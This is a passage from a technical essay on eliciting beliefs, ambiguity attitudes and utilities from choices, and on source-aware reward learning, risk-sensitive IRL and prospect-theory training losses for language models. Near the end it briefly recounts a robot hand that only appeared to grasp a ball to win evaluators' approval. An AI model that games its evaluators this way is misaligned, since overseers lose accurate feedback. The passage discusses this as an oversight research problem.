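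None of these studies estimated a source function from raters' comparisons of language-model answers. The experiments on advice measured reliance, those on track records and driving examined beliefs, and Tak's used urns. They make it plausible that the source of uncertainty affects some feedback, but none measured how much it changes a reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms partly because in more widely used datasets the same person rarely rates the same output twice, which makes it hard to check whether a rater is consistent. Those datasets also lack the information about beliefs needed to explain why a rater prefers a cautious answer.

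## Questions that separate beliefs, attitudes and values

Most records of human choices don't include what people believed when they chose, but a program that can ask its own questions can find out. Experimental economists have designed several sets of questions for this purpose. They compare bets that share an unknown quantity, such as a decision weight, so that this quantity cancels out and the answer depends on a different one.

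### Splitting a range into equally attractive halves

The *exchangeable-events* method, which Aurélien Baillon introduced in 2008, measures beliefs without using any lottery. The researchers in *Unpacking Overconfident Behavior* used it when they moved subject 9's cutoff score until bets on either side of it were equally attractive to her. At that cutoff,

w_S(P(below)) = w_S(P(at or above))

The source function w_S always rises with probability, so two events with equal weights must have equal probabilities. One of the two events must happen, so each has a probability of one half. The researchers did not need to know the shape of her source function or how much she wanted the money.

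They then split each half in the same way, and split the two outermost quarters again. Subject 9's cutoffs were 28%, 32%, 40%, 57% and 67% of the questions right. She therefore thought there was an even chance that her score was between 32% and 57%, and a one-in-eight chance that it was at least 67%.

The method has a built-in test. Subject 9 should find a bet on a score of 32% to 40% as attractive as a bet on a score of 40% to 57%, since each range has a probability of one quarter, although no question compared the two. If she clearly prefers one, no single set of probabilities fits her choices. A student who wants the money more after a good score could still pass this test, so it does not rule out state-dependent utility.

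Finding the cutoffs takes many choices. If each answer halves the remaining range, subject 9's five cutoffs need about 30 choices to be accurate to one percentage point. Measuring a matching probability for each cutoff, which reveals her attitude, takes about 35 more. Later questions also depend on earlier answers. If a careless reply had put her middle cutoff at 45% instead of 40%, all her later choices would have divided the wrong ranges. Gutierrez and Kemel mention a newer version of the method that avoids this dependence.

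### Bets whose beliefs cancel out

*Belief hedging* works in the opposite order. The researcher first measures a person's attitude without knowing that person's beliefs, and can then work out the beliefs from the same answers.

Suppose a researcher wants to know what Nadia thinks a foreign stock index will do next month. The researcher divides the possibilities into three events, exactly one of which will happen, and finds Nadia's matching probability for each event and for its opposite.

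| Event | Matching probability of the event | Matching probability of its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| The index falls by more than 2% | 30% | 60% |
| It moves by 2% or less | 35% | 55% |
| It rises by more than 2% | 45% | 45% |

Let s be the average of the three single events and k the average of the three opposites. With the straight-line relation m = c + dP, Nadia's beliefs drop out of both averages. The believed probabilities of the three events add up to 1, so their average is 1/3 whatever she believes. Those of the opposites add up to 2, so their average is 2/3. Therefore

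s = c + d/3

k = c + 2d/3

Subtracting the first line from the second gives d = 3(k − s), and adding them gives k + s = 2c + d. The pessimism index is 1 − d − 2c and the insensitivity index is 1 − d, so

b = 1 − k − s

a = 1 − 3(k − s)

For Nadia, s is 1.10/3 and k is 1.60/3, which gives b = 0.1 and a = 0.5, so her line is m = 0.2 + 0.5P. Solving for P turns her matching probabilities of 30%, 35% and 45% into beliefs of 20%, 30% and 50%. An observer who took the matching probabilities as beliefs, and scaled them down to add up to 100%, would get 27%, 32% and 41%, and would underestimate her belief in a rise by 9 percentage points.

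The method needs at least three events. Nadia's matching probabilities for being on time and for being late on her familiar road, 86% and 14%, add up to 100%, so the researcher could mistake them for her beliefs. Suppose the researcher divides "on time" into "early" and "just in time", which she considers 50% and 40% likely. Her three matching probabilities are then 50%, 41% and 14%, which add up to 105%. Her beliefs would add up to 100%, so the extra five points show her insensitivity.

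In *Belief hedges*, Baillon and colleagues show that the two indexes are valid under all the popular theories of ambiguity, even if people do not follow expected utility when the odds are known. The last step, recovering Nadia's beliefs, also assumed that her attitude follows a straight line. If it followed some other curve, the researcher would have to know or estimate its shape.

Small mistakes in the answers also matter more at this step. If each matching probability has an independent error of about five points, the error in b is typically about 0.04, and the error in a is three times as large. Even if the researcher knew Nadia's line exactly, a five-point error in a matching probability would become a ten-point error in the belief, because her line has a slope of one half. If a person gives nearly the same answer whatever the event, her slope is close to zero and her beliefs cannot be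 recovered. Gutierrez and Kemel found large standard errors in their estimates for individuals, and they point out that the simple formulas give no measure of precision for a single person.

Still, the questions are practical outside a laboratory. Gutierrez and Kemel used them online with 201 people to compare bets on the weather in Paris and Belgrade. Each person valued six bets per city in cash instead of matching them to lotteries, since many people find cash easier than probabilities. This took about 60 simple choices. The software blocked smartphones and froze the buttons for two seconds at each question to stop people rushing. *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample* reports that matching probabilities also predicted real behavior. People with higher insensitivity were less likely to own stocks or a private business.

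### Holding the event fixed to measure values

A program for learning how much people value outcomes may not need to learn what they believe. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, designed the *trade-off method* for such cases. All its questions use the same event, whose decision weight W may be unknown.

The researcher chooses a starting outcome x₀ and two fixed outcomes, r and a better one R, both worse than x₀. The person then states the outcome x₁ that would make her indifferent between two gambles. One pays x₁ if the event happens and r if it does not, while the other pays x₀ if it happens and R if it does not. The researcher repeats the question with x₁ in place of x₀, and her answer is x₂. Her two answers imply that

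W·U(x₁) + (1 − W)·U(r) = W·U(x₀) + (1 − W)·U(R)

W·U(x₂) + (1 − W)·U(r) = W·U(x₁) + (1 − W)·U(R)

so W·[U(x₁) − U(x₀)] = (1 − W)·[U(R) − U(r)] = W·[U(x₂) − U(x₁)]

Dividing by W shows that the step from x₀ to x₁ is worth as much to her as the step from x₁ to x₂. Further questions produce a ladder of outcomes with equal steps in utility. W can be any weight above zero, as long as it stays constant. This requires r and R to stay on the same side of the ladder, because an event's weight can change when its outcome switches from the better one to the worse one. The researcher can even describe the event in words. Two people may understand "probably" quite differently without affecting the result, provided each gives the word the same weight every time.

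In Wakker and Deneffe's first experiment, people imagined that they had one of two diseases and had to choose an operation immediately. If they had disease 1, the usual operation would give them five years to live and a new one would give them two. If they had disease 2, the usual operation would give them six years, and they had to say how many years the new one would have to give for the two operations to be equally good. The average answer was 11.3 years. Repeating the question gave 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. The first increase was just over five years and the last was over eight, so later years were worth somewhat less to people than earlier ones.

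Some participants also answered a more traditional question. They compared living x₁ years for certain with a gamble between x₄ years and six years, and stated the chance of x₄ that would make the gamble equally good. Since x₁ is a quarter of the way up the ladder, expected utility predicts an answer of 25%. A second experiment asked similar questions about investment returns.

| Position on the ladder | Average chance required, years of life | Average chance required, money |
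|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 53.5% | 35.8% |
| One half | 69.8% | 56.3% |
| Three quarters | 87.5% | 79.3% |

An analyst who used only the traditional question would conclude that the first few extra years are worth more than half of the whole gain, and that the utility curve bends much more sharply for life-years than for money. The trade-off ladders gave about the same curve for both. Wakker and Deneffe conclude that people valued life-years and money fairly similarly, but departed further from expected utility when their lives were at stake. Part of the gap may come from the form of the question, since people asked to answer with a probability tend to pay more attention to probabilities.

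Sixteen of the 81 people who gave complete or nearly complete ladders added the same amount at every step. This could mean that each additional unit was worth the same to them, but it is also the easiest way to get through the questions, and it makes utility look linear whatever the person values. Errors also accumulate along the ladder. If each answer has an independent error of the same size, the ninth step will be off by about three times as much as the first. The researcher can check for errors by rebuilding the ladder with a different event or different values of r and R.

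The ladder also cannot detect some differences in value. If a person wants every outcome twice as much when the event happens, the steps are still equal. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues, in *Source-dependence of utility and loss aversion*, extend the method to test whether people have the same utility for outcomes when the odds are known and when they are unknown. Source functions rely on the assumption that utility is the same, because they attribute the whole difference between sources to the weights. A researcher who has measured utility can then measure the weights, and van de Kuilen and Wakker (2009) describe a method that finds midpoints on the scale of weights without assuming a formula for the curve.

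### Asking for probabilities outright

It would be much quicker to ask people how likely they think something is. Fox and Tversky, in *A Belief-Based Account of Decision under Uncertainty*, based their two-stage model on such answers, which it treats like known chances. A bet that pays x if event A happens is worth

v(x) · w(P(A))

where P(A) is the judged probability, w is the person's weighting curve for known chances and v is the value of the prize. Fox and Tversky tested the model with bets on the 1995 professional basketball playoffs and on a simulated economy. They predicted what each bet was worth to a person from the probability that person had stated and the price he or she put on a lottery with the same odds. The results agreed with the model.

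Stated probabilities, however, depend on how finely the possibilities are divided. People's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to nearly 100%, but when they divided the possibilities more finely, the probabilities of the parts added up to more than the probability of the whole. Bet prices followed the same pattern. Fox and Tversky explain this with *support theory*, in which people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. "The index will fall" may seem less likely than "the index will fall because of a war, a banking crisis or something else", although both describe the same outcome. A program that asks people for probabilities would therefore infer different beliefs depending on the wording.

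The simple version of the model also excludes source preference. If people treat their own judgments like known chances, they should be indifferent between betting on a football game they consider 75% certain and drawing from a bag in which 75% of the chips win, but Heath and Tversky's experts were not indifferent.

Wakker, in *On the Composition of Risk Preference and Belief* (2004), arrives at a similar division without asking anyone for a probability. He writes the decision weight of an event as

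W(A) = w(F(A))

and finds F(A) by asking which known chance of a prize is as good as a bet on A. F(A) is therefore the matching probability. His theorem states that F behaves much like people's spoken judgments, with parts that add up to more than the whole, exactly when a person is less sensitive to unknown probabilities than to known ones. Most experiments find that people are.

This makes F look like a measure of belief, but Wakker shows that it cannot measure belief alone. In Ellsberg's two-urn problem, the F values for red and black from the unknown urn add up to less than 1, although one of the two must be drawn. If beliefs about an event and its opposite must add up to 1, F must also include a dislike of the unknown urn, for which Wakker suggests a third layer. Nadia's answers about the stock index fall short in the same way, since each event and its opposite total 90%.

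The methods therefore divide the same answers differently. If Nadia said that the three movements of the index had chances of 30%, 35% and 45%, the two-stage model would count the excess over 100% as part of her belief. Belief hedging assumes that her real beliefs add up to 100% and counts the rest as attitude. Which division is better depends partly on what a program will do with it. If Nadia is about to receive new information, the program needs probabilities it can update, and ones that add up to 110% are little use for that.

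### Paying people for accurate probabilities

Economists often distrust unpaid answers, so they use *scoring rules*, which pay people according to the accuracy of the probabilities they state. Under one common rule, a person who states probability r for an event receives 1 − (1 − r)² if it happens and 1 − r² if it does not, for example in units of €10. Someone who maximizes her expected payment will state the probability she believes.

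That guarantee fails for a person with a source function. Suppose that Nadia is paid by this rule for predictions about the stock index, and that her utility for money is linear. If she states a probability above 50%, she earns more when the event happens, so the event has a weight of w_S(P). The report that is best for her then equals this weight and not her belief. Her attitude to the index (a = 0.5, b = 0.1) leads to the following reports:

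| What Nadia believes | What it pays her to report |
|---|---|
| 10% | 35% |
| 30% | 45% |
| 40% to 60% | 50% |
| 70% | 55% |
| 90% | 65% |

Nadia's reports for an event and its opposite always add up to 100%, so a consistency check would miss the problem. A program would conclude that she knows little about the market, even though she has quite definite opinions. Gutierrez and Kemel reject ordinary scoring rules for this reason, as does *Unpacking Overconfident Behavior*. Nadia has no such reason to shade her answers when the questions are unpaid, but she may not think hard about them without an incentive.

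### Questions for a program that learns values

A program learning what someone wants could use the same cancellations. The easiest change is to make every option in a question depend on the same event. For instance, if trips to Rome and Lisbon are both prizes for the same coin toss, the program can still rank them correctly.

The event's decision weight can still make the answers less informative. If the weight is 0.3, the difference in value between the trips shrinks to 0.3 of its full size while the noise stays the same. When that difference is small, the program needs about 11 times as many answers to measure it equally well. A question about outcomes that are certain ("Would you rather go to Rome or Lisbon?") avoids this problem.

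Questions about outcomes that are certain can also show that an inferred reward is wrong. The program that wrongly inferred that Nadia enjoyed the familiar road could have asked which road she would take if she knew that both were clear and equally fast. She would say that she didn't care, which would show that her preference is related to uncertainty. The program could then use belief hedging on arrival times to find out whether she mistrusts the unfamiliar road or judges it correctly but dislikes depending on it.

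Developers could split the ratings that train language models in a similar way. In the earlier example, a user with a broken boiler might be told which part to replace or advised to call an engineer. A rater normally gives one verdict, which combines her belief about the diagnosis, her attitude to uncertainty about heating and the value of each result. The developer could instead ask which response is better if the diagnosis is right, which is better if it is wrong, and how likely it is to be right. The first two questions involve no uncertainty about the diagnosis.

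They would establish only an order, with a correct diagnosis best, the engineer next and a wrong diagnosis last. Deciding when the language model should risk a guess also requires measuring how much better each result is than the next. If the rater were asked to compare the engineer with a gamble, her answer would again depend on her decision weights. A trade-off ladder could measure the gaps without involving those weights if the results can vary in small steps, such as hours without heating or the size of the repair bill.

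A program would have to repeat its questions about attitude for each source. *Ambiguity aversion and the degree of ambiguity* (2024) observes that a person's attitude to one source is a poor guide to how she will treat another. In its example, knowing that someone had invested in the Dow, an American stock index, would reveal little about whether she would invest in Japan's Nikkei. The paper proposes making predictions across sources based on how much information a person has about each. If this worked well, the program could ask far fewer questions.

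Gains and losses also need separate questions. Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, found that people avoided ambiguity for likely gains and unlikely losses but sought it for unlikely gains and likely losses. A program that measured Nadia's attitude to ambiguity with prizes could therefore advise her about insurance as if she avoided ambiguity when she seeks it, or the reverse.

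### Comprehension, incentives and values that resist betting

Some people cannot answer these questions. In the online experiment on test scores, 47 of the 408 people who started failed a screening question, and a fifth of the rest got at least two of five comprehension questions wrong. Wakker and Deneffe had to drop 13 of the 54 people in their experiment on life-years. One said he could not answer, three left questions blank and five gave answers implying they would rather die sooner. The other four reached a point where no number of extra years would have made them indifferent. Researchers can leave such people out of an average, but a personal assistant has to serve them too, and they may differ from the people who find the questions easy.

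Paying people based on their choices encourages careful answers, but it can also reward false answers when each question depends on the previous answers. Suppose a man values a bet as much as a lottery with a 40% chance of winning. To find this figure, a program first offers him a choice between the bet and a lottery with a 50% chance. It raises the lottery's chance each time he picks the bet and lowers it each time he picks the lottery. After four choices, one is drawn at random and he receives the option he picked.

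If he is honest, the program offers him lotteries of 50%, 25%, 37.5% and 43.75%. He takes the best option each time, and his choices are worth a 43% chance of the prize on average. If he pretends to prefer the bet in the first question, the next lotteries are 75%, 62.5% and 56.25%. He takes all three, and his average rises to 58%. The program then estimates that he values the bet at between 50% and 56%.

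The solution is to fix the list of possible questions in advance, draw the question to be played for real from the whole list, and use the person's answers to fill in the choices they never saw. A false answer can then only leave them worse off. Gutierrez and Kemel used adaptive questions to fill in such lists, then let people review and correct every choice before confirming. The trade-off method is harder to protect against false answers because each answer becomes a prize in the next gamble. A person who overstates x₁ will therefore face richer gambles afterwards. Wakker and Deneffe avoided this problem by asking only about hypothetical outcomes.

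No payment scheme helps when people can benefit from lying because it changes how the program later behaves. If two housemates share a thermostat that learns how much each of them minds the cold, both have a reason to exaggerate. This is less of a problem for an assistant with a single user, though even that user might overstate a preference to stop the assistant from questioning it.

Other things people value do not work as prizes in bets. An experimenter cannot award extra years of life, and offering a chance of a friend's forgiveness would probably reveal more about how people react to the offer than about how much they value the friendship. The trade-off method also needs outcomes that can vary in small steps. A program can add nights to a holiday in Lisbon until it is as good as one in Rome, but it cannot adjust a promise this way, because a promise is either kept or broken.

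Bets are worst at revealing beliefs when the event matters more to the person than the prize, as it does for the man whose wife faces a dangerous operation. *Calibrating the Subjective* (2024) cites a new method that gets around this problem by using a suitable proxy for the event. Asking the man directly, which economists distrust, can also help. He can say that he thinks his wife's chances are even, and his answer need not depend on what €100 would be worth to him if she died.

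## Reward learning with source-dependent choice models

Much of the data a program could learn from was recorded by someone else, such as years of driving data, and the program can't ask the drivers what they believed. Its model of how people choose therefore has to allow for their attitudes to uncertainty. Researchers have been relaxing the assumptions in that model since at least 2017, in work called *risk-sensitive* inverse reinforcement learning.

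### Drivers, passengers and buyers

Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, begin with Ellsberg's urns and argue that drivers are probably averse to unknown odds too. In their model, which resembles max-min expected utility, a driver judges each action by its average cost under the worst of a set of probability distributions. She is neutral toward risk if the set contains only the true distribution, and prepares for the worst possible outcome if it contains every distribution. The learner starts with every distribution and uses each observed action to rule some out. For example, a driver who stays close behind another car can't be guarding against a high chance that it will brake.

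Ten people tested this by using a joystick to drive a simulated car, following another car as closely as possible without passing it. Every two seconds the car in front made a random move, and 2.5% of the time it slowed sharply. The drivers knew the possible moves but not the odds, which they could partly learn in practice. Some dropped back just before each move and then closed the gap, while others stayed close throughout. With one minute of training data per person, the method predicted following distance better than a risk-neutral model for eight of the ten, cutting the error by about 30% in the best cases. For one driver, the method's error was about twice the risk-neutral model's (11.6 against 5.6), because it had ruled out almost none of the possible distributions.

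A pure worst-case rule like this one can't describe someone who likes betting on herself. The game also had only one source of uncertainty, the car in front, so it could not show whether drivers guard less against their own mistakes than against other people's.

Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, extended the method to drivers who plan for several random moves in a row. They point out that no utility function for the prizes can explain Ellsberg's choices, because people distort the probabilities, not the rewards. This is a problem for several other risk-sensitive learners, which adjust only how people value outcomes.

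*Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Methods* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) uses prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's model in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and usually mind losses more. The algorithm uses a person's behavior to infer the shape of their value curve, which relates the size of a gain or loss to how much it matters to them. In one test, a simulated passenger decided whether to take a ride at the current price or wait, with prices and travel times drawn from Uber data for Washington, D.C. For passengers with prospect-theory curves, the learned probability of taking the ride differed from the true one by an average of 0.6 to 2.3 percentage points. Because the passengers were simulated, the test shows that the algorithm can recover such a curve if there is one, but not that real passengers have one. The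 method can also model how people distort probabilities, but only when there are two possible events.

Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, leave the probabilities unchanged and learn a utility function U for the total reward a person collects. The person chooses the plan with the highest average value of U(total reward), so she can act differently in the same situation depending on what she has already won. She might choose a gamble that pays €150 or nothing over a certain €50 if she already has €1,000, but take the €50 if she has nothing. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do at each point in a short game, and ten gave plans that depended on their winnings so far, which ordinary IRL can't describe.

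The clearest evidence that a wrong attitude damages inferred values comes from Qian and Yu (2026), in *Inferring Heterogeneous Private Valuations from Offline Market Data*. They used records of more than 9,000 experimental markets in which the organizers had told each buyer what the goods were worth to them, so the true values were known. Their learner treats a buyer as maximizing roughly

average return − (γ/2) × variance of return

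where a positive γ means that the buyer avoids risk and a negative γ that the buyer seeks it. The learner looks for the buyers' values and the single γ that best explain all the bids. Its average error was 22.6, compared with 56.6 for the best of the other methods. Those methods differed in more than their treatment of risk, so the whole gap isn't due to γ. But when Qian and Yu deliberately gave their own learner a positive γ, it underestimated most values.

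Buyers with different values and attitudes to risk can make the same bid. A cautious buyer who values an item at 100 might bid 90 to be sure of getting it. A buyer who values it at 200 and enjoys risk might also bid 90, hoping for a bargain. A learner that mistakes the second buyer for the first will infer a value of 100, half the true value.

None of these learners allows a person to weight the same probability differently depending on its source. Each would have to give Nadia the same attitude for the familiar road and the unfamiliar one.

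### Training losses from prospect theory

Prospect theory has also entered the training of language models. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train a model on single answers that people have marked as good or bad, without needing comparisons. For each answer, they calculate r, the logarithm of how much more likely the model in training is to give it than a fixed reference model. They subtract a reference point z, which estimates the average of r over the model's answers. A good answer then has the value

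λ / (1 + exp(−β(r − z)))

and for a bad answer the sign of r − z is reversed. Training raises the total value. The number β controls how quickly the curve levels off, which stands for risk aversion, and λ sets how much good and bad answers count.

On a test of school mathematics, a model trained this way scored 53.5%, compared with 40% for the same model trained directly on comparisons. Replacing the curve with a straight line reduced the score on a set of reasoning problems from 52.6% to 6.1%. These tests measure what the trained model can do, and provide little evidence about whether the method describes the raters. The recommended settings suggest that it may not, since the median person in Kahneman and Tversky's experiments weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, but Ethayarajh and colleagues found that weighting good answers 1 to 1.5 times as heavily as bad ones usually works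 best.

KTO leaves out prospect theory's decision weights, on the grounds that people never see the full range of answers a model might give. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) restores the weights and assumes that people overestimate the chance of extreme outputs and underestimate the chance of typical ones, following the curve psychologists fitted to bets on money. In the paper's example, a 20% chance of winning $100 has a weight of 0.3, and a 60% chance of winning $50 has a weight of 0.5.

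They make two changes to existing training methods. They regularly replace the reference model with a recent version of the model in training, and before calculating the loss, they limit how far the two models' probabilities for each word or part of a word can differ. With these changes, training on a fixed set of answers worked as well as the slower method of generating new answers throughout training. According to Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human*, the trained model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo at following instructions rose from just over 15% to roughly 25%. The developers of GLM-5, a Chinese coding model, combined this approach with training on newly generated answers, according to the same article.

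Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model. The limits on probabilities, the part that represents human weighting, closed the rest of the gap. The method's success is therefore weak evidence that people perceive a model's outputs as the theory predicts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the shape of the curve without measuring it.

The uncertainty in this method also differs from the rater's. The curve applies to uncertainty about which answer the model will produce, whereas a rater who reads that her boiler needs a new part is unsure whether the diagnosis is right. Liu and colleagues ask whether each person should have their own curve. Even with her own curve, a rater would have the same one for heating, which she may know nothing about, as for a subject she teaches.

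### A learner with a curve for each source

A source-aware learner would put source functions into the Boltzmann rule. None of the systems described so far does this, so the learner below combines parts of those systems with the straight-line model of decision weights.

Suppose option j pays x if an event from source S happens and a worse outcome y if it does not, and person i gives the event a probability P between 0 and 1. The learner assumes that

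W = c_iS + d_iS P

V_ij = W U_i(x) + (1 − W) U_i(y)

and that the person chooses option j with probability

exp(V_ij/σ_i) / Σ exp(V_ik/σ_i)

where the sum runs over all the available options k. It then looks for the utilities, attitudes and noise that make the recorded choices most probable. Requiring c and d to be at least 0 and to add up to at most 1 keeps the weights in the right range. They also determine the pessimism and insensitivity indexes. If c is 0 and d is 1 for every source, this is the standard learner, so the data can still favor the standard model.

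Chance is a natural reference source. If the learner sets c = 0 and d = 1 for known odds, the weights for every other source are matching probabilities. This assumption is convenient but often wrong. The paid students in the experiment on share prices and temperatures had an average insensitivity of 0.30 even for known chances. If the records include choices between sure outcomes, whose weight is exactly 1, the learner can use them to measure utility and then estimate a curve for chance too.

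With 100 people and ten sources, there are 2,000 attitude parameters, and most people will have made few choices involving most sources. A *hierarchical prior* deals with this by letting the estimates inform one another. For pessimism, the learner could assume that

b_iS = m_S + t_i + e_iS

where m_S is the average attitude to the source, t_i is the person's general pessimism, and e_iS is whatever is particular to that person and source. A newcomer starts at the average for each source. As her choices accumulate, they change the estimate for the sources she has faced and, through t_i, for the others too. The share-price and temperature experiment gives some support for including t_i, since pessimism there seemed to be partly a personal trait.

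The learner needs particular kinds of choices to tell these quantities apart:

| Choices in the records | What they determine | What the learner may confuse without them |
|---|---|---|
| Bets for and against the same event | Pessimism | A dislike of the source and a low belief |
| Bets at several believed probabilities | Insensitivity | A general liking for the source and a weak response to its odds |
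| The same outcome from two sources, or from one source and for certain | The utility of the outcome | A heavier weight and a better prize |

The last row matters most for learning values. Suppose a prize appears only in bets from one source, and losing has zero utility. Doubling c and d and halving the prize's utility would leave the value of every bet unchanged, as long as the weights stay below 1. To tell these cases apart, the learner needs another choice that involves the same prize and a different weight.

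The learner also needs P, the person's beliefs about the events. If nobody recorded these beliefs, the learner can infer them from bets on three or more events that cover every possibility, as in belief hedging. Even with all of this, the learner assumes that the source changes the weight of a prize and not its value. A person whose utility depends on the event could make the same choices.

### Correcting the ranking of two trips

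One example of the extra curve's effect is the average student who preferred a bet on her score for a weekend in Lisbon to a coin toss for a weekend in Rome. Suppose Lisbon is worth 100 to her, Rome is worth 130, and σ = 10. She believes the bet on her score has a 50% chance of winning, but its weight is 0.689. The bet is then worth 0.689 × 100 = 68.9 to her, and the coin toss is worth 0.5 × 130 = 65. Dividing the difference of 3.9 by σ gives log-odds of 0.39, so she chooses the bet on her score about 60% of the time.

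A standard learner that knows σ and her belief solves

(0.5L − 0.5R)/10 = 0.39

where L and R are the values of the two trips, and concludes that Lisbon is worth 7.8 more than Rome.

Now suppose the records also show her choosing between a bet on her score and a coin toss when both pay for Lisbon. She prefers her score by 68.9 − 50 = 18.9, which leads her to choose it 87% of the time. The standard learner has to predict 50%, whatever value it gives Lisbon. A source-aware learner with an unknown weight W has two equations:

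WL − 0.5R = 3.9

WL − 0.5L = 18.9

Subtracting the second from the first removes W and gives 0.5L − 0.5R = −15, so Rome is worth 30 more than Lisbon. With 100 choices of each kind, the typical error in this difference is about 7, so the learner would very probably get the order right.

To find W itself, the learner needs to know how much Lisbon is worth. It could infer this from how often the student picks a 60% lottery over a 50% lottery for the same trip. If Lisbon is worth 100, the student picks the better lottery 73% of the time, and the learner can then work out that W is 0.689.

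The shape of the curve still matters. The straight line fitted to the average student's five matching probabilities gives an even chance a weight of only 0.63. A learner that assumed this line and knew that Lisbon was worth 100 would estimate Rome's value at about 118 from the first set of choices. It would rank the trips correctly but understate the difference between them by 12.

### Missing labels and scarce data

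In the example, someone had labeled one bet as depending on Nadia's score and the other as depending on a coin. A record of her drive to work contains a route and an arrival time, but not whether she thought of the risk of delay as a matter of traffic, weather or her own skill. The learner could try several ways of grouping events into sources and keep the one that best predicts choices it hasn't seen. Those choices should include new odds, because a learner that puts every event in its own group can fit a separate weight to each one, but those weights don't predict what Nadia will do when the chance of a delay changes.

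Flexible models also need more data. With only a minute of behavior from one driver, Majumdar and colleagues ruled out almost no distributions, and a cruder model made better predictions. A source-aware learner should fall back on the standard model when a person's choices are too few to support a more flexible one.

A hierarchical prior helps here, but it can distort estimates for people whose attitudes differ from the majority's. Suppose the average pessimism index for a local source is −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across people. One woman's choices suggest an index of 0.1, with a standard error of 0.2. The program weights her choices and the average equally and estimates −0.05, which implies that she likes the source, although her own choices suggest that she dislikes it. If 16 times as many choices still suggested 0.1, the standard error would fall to 0.05 and the estimate would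 rise to 0.08.

One in five people in the bets on presidents preferred the foreign bet, so such errors would not be rare. If the population consists of distinct groups, the learner could assume two or more typical attitudes instead of one average and estimate which group each person belongs to. It would then need fewer choices from each person in the minority.

### Changes of plan

Sequences of choices are harder, because people with nonlinear decision weights may make plans they later abandon. Suppose Nadia's unfamiliar road has two stretches, each with a 90% chance of being clear. If both are clear, she arrives on time, which is worth €20 to her. If either is blocked, she arrives very late, which is worth nothing. Between the stretches, she can leave her car at a station and take a train that always runs but arrives slightly late, which is worth €14.

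At home, she compares two plans. Driving all the way has an 81% chance of success, to which she gives a weight of 0.605. Driving to the station and taking the train has a 90% chance, with a weight of 0.65. The plans are worth

drive all the way: 0.605 × 20 = €12.10

take the train: 0.65 × 14 = €9.10

so she sets out intending to drive all the way. When she reaches the station, only one uncertain stretch remains. Driving on is now worth 0.65 × 20 = €13, and the train is worth €14, so she takes the train. She has learned nothing unexpected, and her values haven't changed.

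This could not happen under expected utility, because the first stretch would multiply the value of both plans by 0.9 and leave their order the same. IRL depends on this property because it first calculates the value of being at the station, then uses that to calculate the value of setting off. For Nadia, this backward calculation values driving all the way at 0.65 × 13 = €8.45, but she values it at €12.10 when she plans the whole trip.

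A learner also has to model correctly whether she foresees her change of mind. Suppose she could also take a tram from home, and the tram is worth €10 to her. If she doesn't foresee the change, she drives, because she expects €12.10. If she foresees it, she knows that she will end up on the train, so she values the drive at €9.10 and takes the tram. A learner that wrongly assumes she foresees the change, and observes that she usually drives, would have to infer that she gets at least €0.90 of extra pleasure from driving.

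Ratliff and Mazumdar avoid the problem by evaluating one step at a time, which keeps the backward calculation and makes plans consistent. With Nadia's weights, however, the value of a road would then depend on how many steps the analyst divides it into. Majumdar and colleagues avoid the problem because the drivers in their model look ahead to only one random move, so they never form a longer plan that they could later abandon.

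Lazzati and Metelli restore the backward calculation by adding the reward collected so far to the description of each situation. This works because their model leaves probabilities undistorted. It wouldn't help with Nadia, who has collected nothing by the time she reaches the station. She changes her mind because the risk of the first stretch has passed.

The problem is less serious for a rater who compares two finished answers, since she makes only one choice. It becomes serious again when she judges an agent's plan with several uncertain steps.

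### Models that only need to cover the person

The learner may not need an exact model of each person. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study what information it needs about an evaluator who may misunderstand what an AI system did. In an early experiment, evaluators approved of a robot hand that appeared to be grasping a ball but was only in front of it. A learner with accurate information about the evaluators' beliefs could reward grasping the ball instead of appearing to grasp it.

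In this theory, an evaluator judges behavior by its features, such as whether a piece of code works or has a security flaw. Each feature contributes to her feedback by how strongly she believes it is present, multiplied by how much she likes it, and her feedback is the sum of these contributions. The true value is the same sum, but with each feature's actual strength in place of the strength she believes it has. A *belief model* specifies the features, their actual and believed strengths, and the possible rewards.

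Feedback can be consistent with several rewards even if the learner knows the belief model. If an evaluator never notices security flaws in the code she sees, her feedback would be the same whether she hated flaws or loved them. One sample in which she notices a flaw is enough to tell which, even if she misses flaws elsewhere. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when the feedback determines the value of every behavior.

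A substitute model *covers* the true one if, for every reward the true model allows, the substitute has a reward that gives the same feedback and the same true values. Lang and Forré prove that if a substitute is complete and covers the true model, a learner finds the correct values by fitting the substitute to the feedback, even without access to the true model.

Their theory concerns beliefs about behavior, but the same algebra can deal with an unknown decision weight. Let r be the value to Nadia of arriving on time, compared with a value of zero for arriving late. She values the unfamiliar road at 0.65r when it has a 90% chance of being clear, but the learner does not know the 0.65. It could use the substitute

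value she gives the road = 0.9r + g

where g is an adjustable term that affects her judgment of this gamble but does not count as part of her reward. Whatever her weight is, some g makes the equation true, so the substitute covers every possible attitude.

If Nadia values the road at €13, that value alone doesn't determine r and g, because r could be €20 with g at −€5, or about €14.40 with g at zero. One judgment about arriving on time for certain would show that r is €20, so g must be −€5. The ordinary learner also inferred the −€5 earlier, but wrongly treated it as a dislike of the road. A learner with the covering model would leave g out when both roads are clear, and would correctly predict that Nadia has no preference between them.

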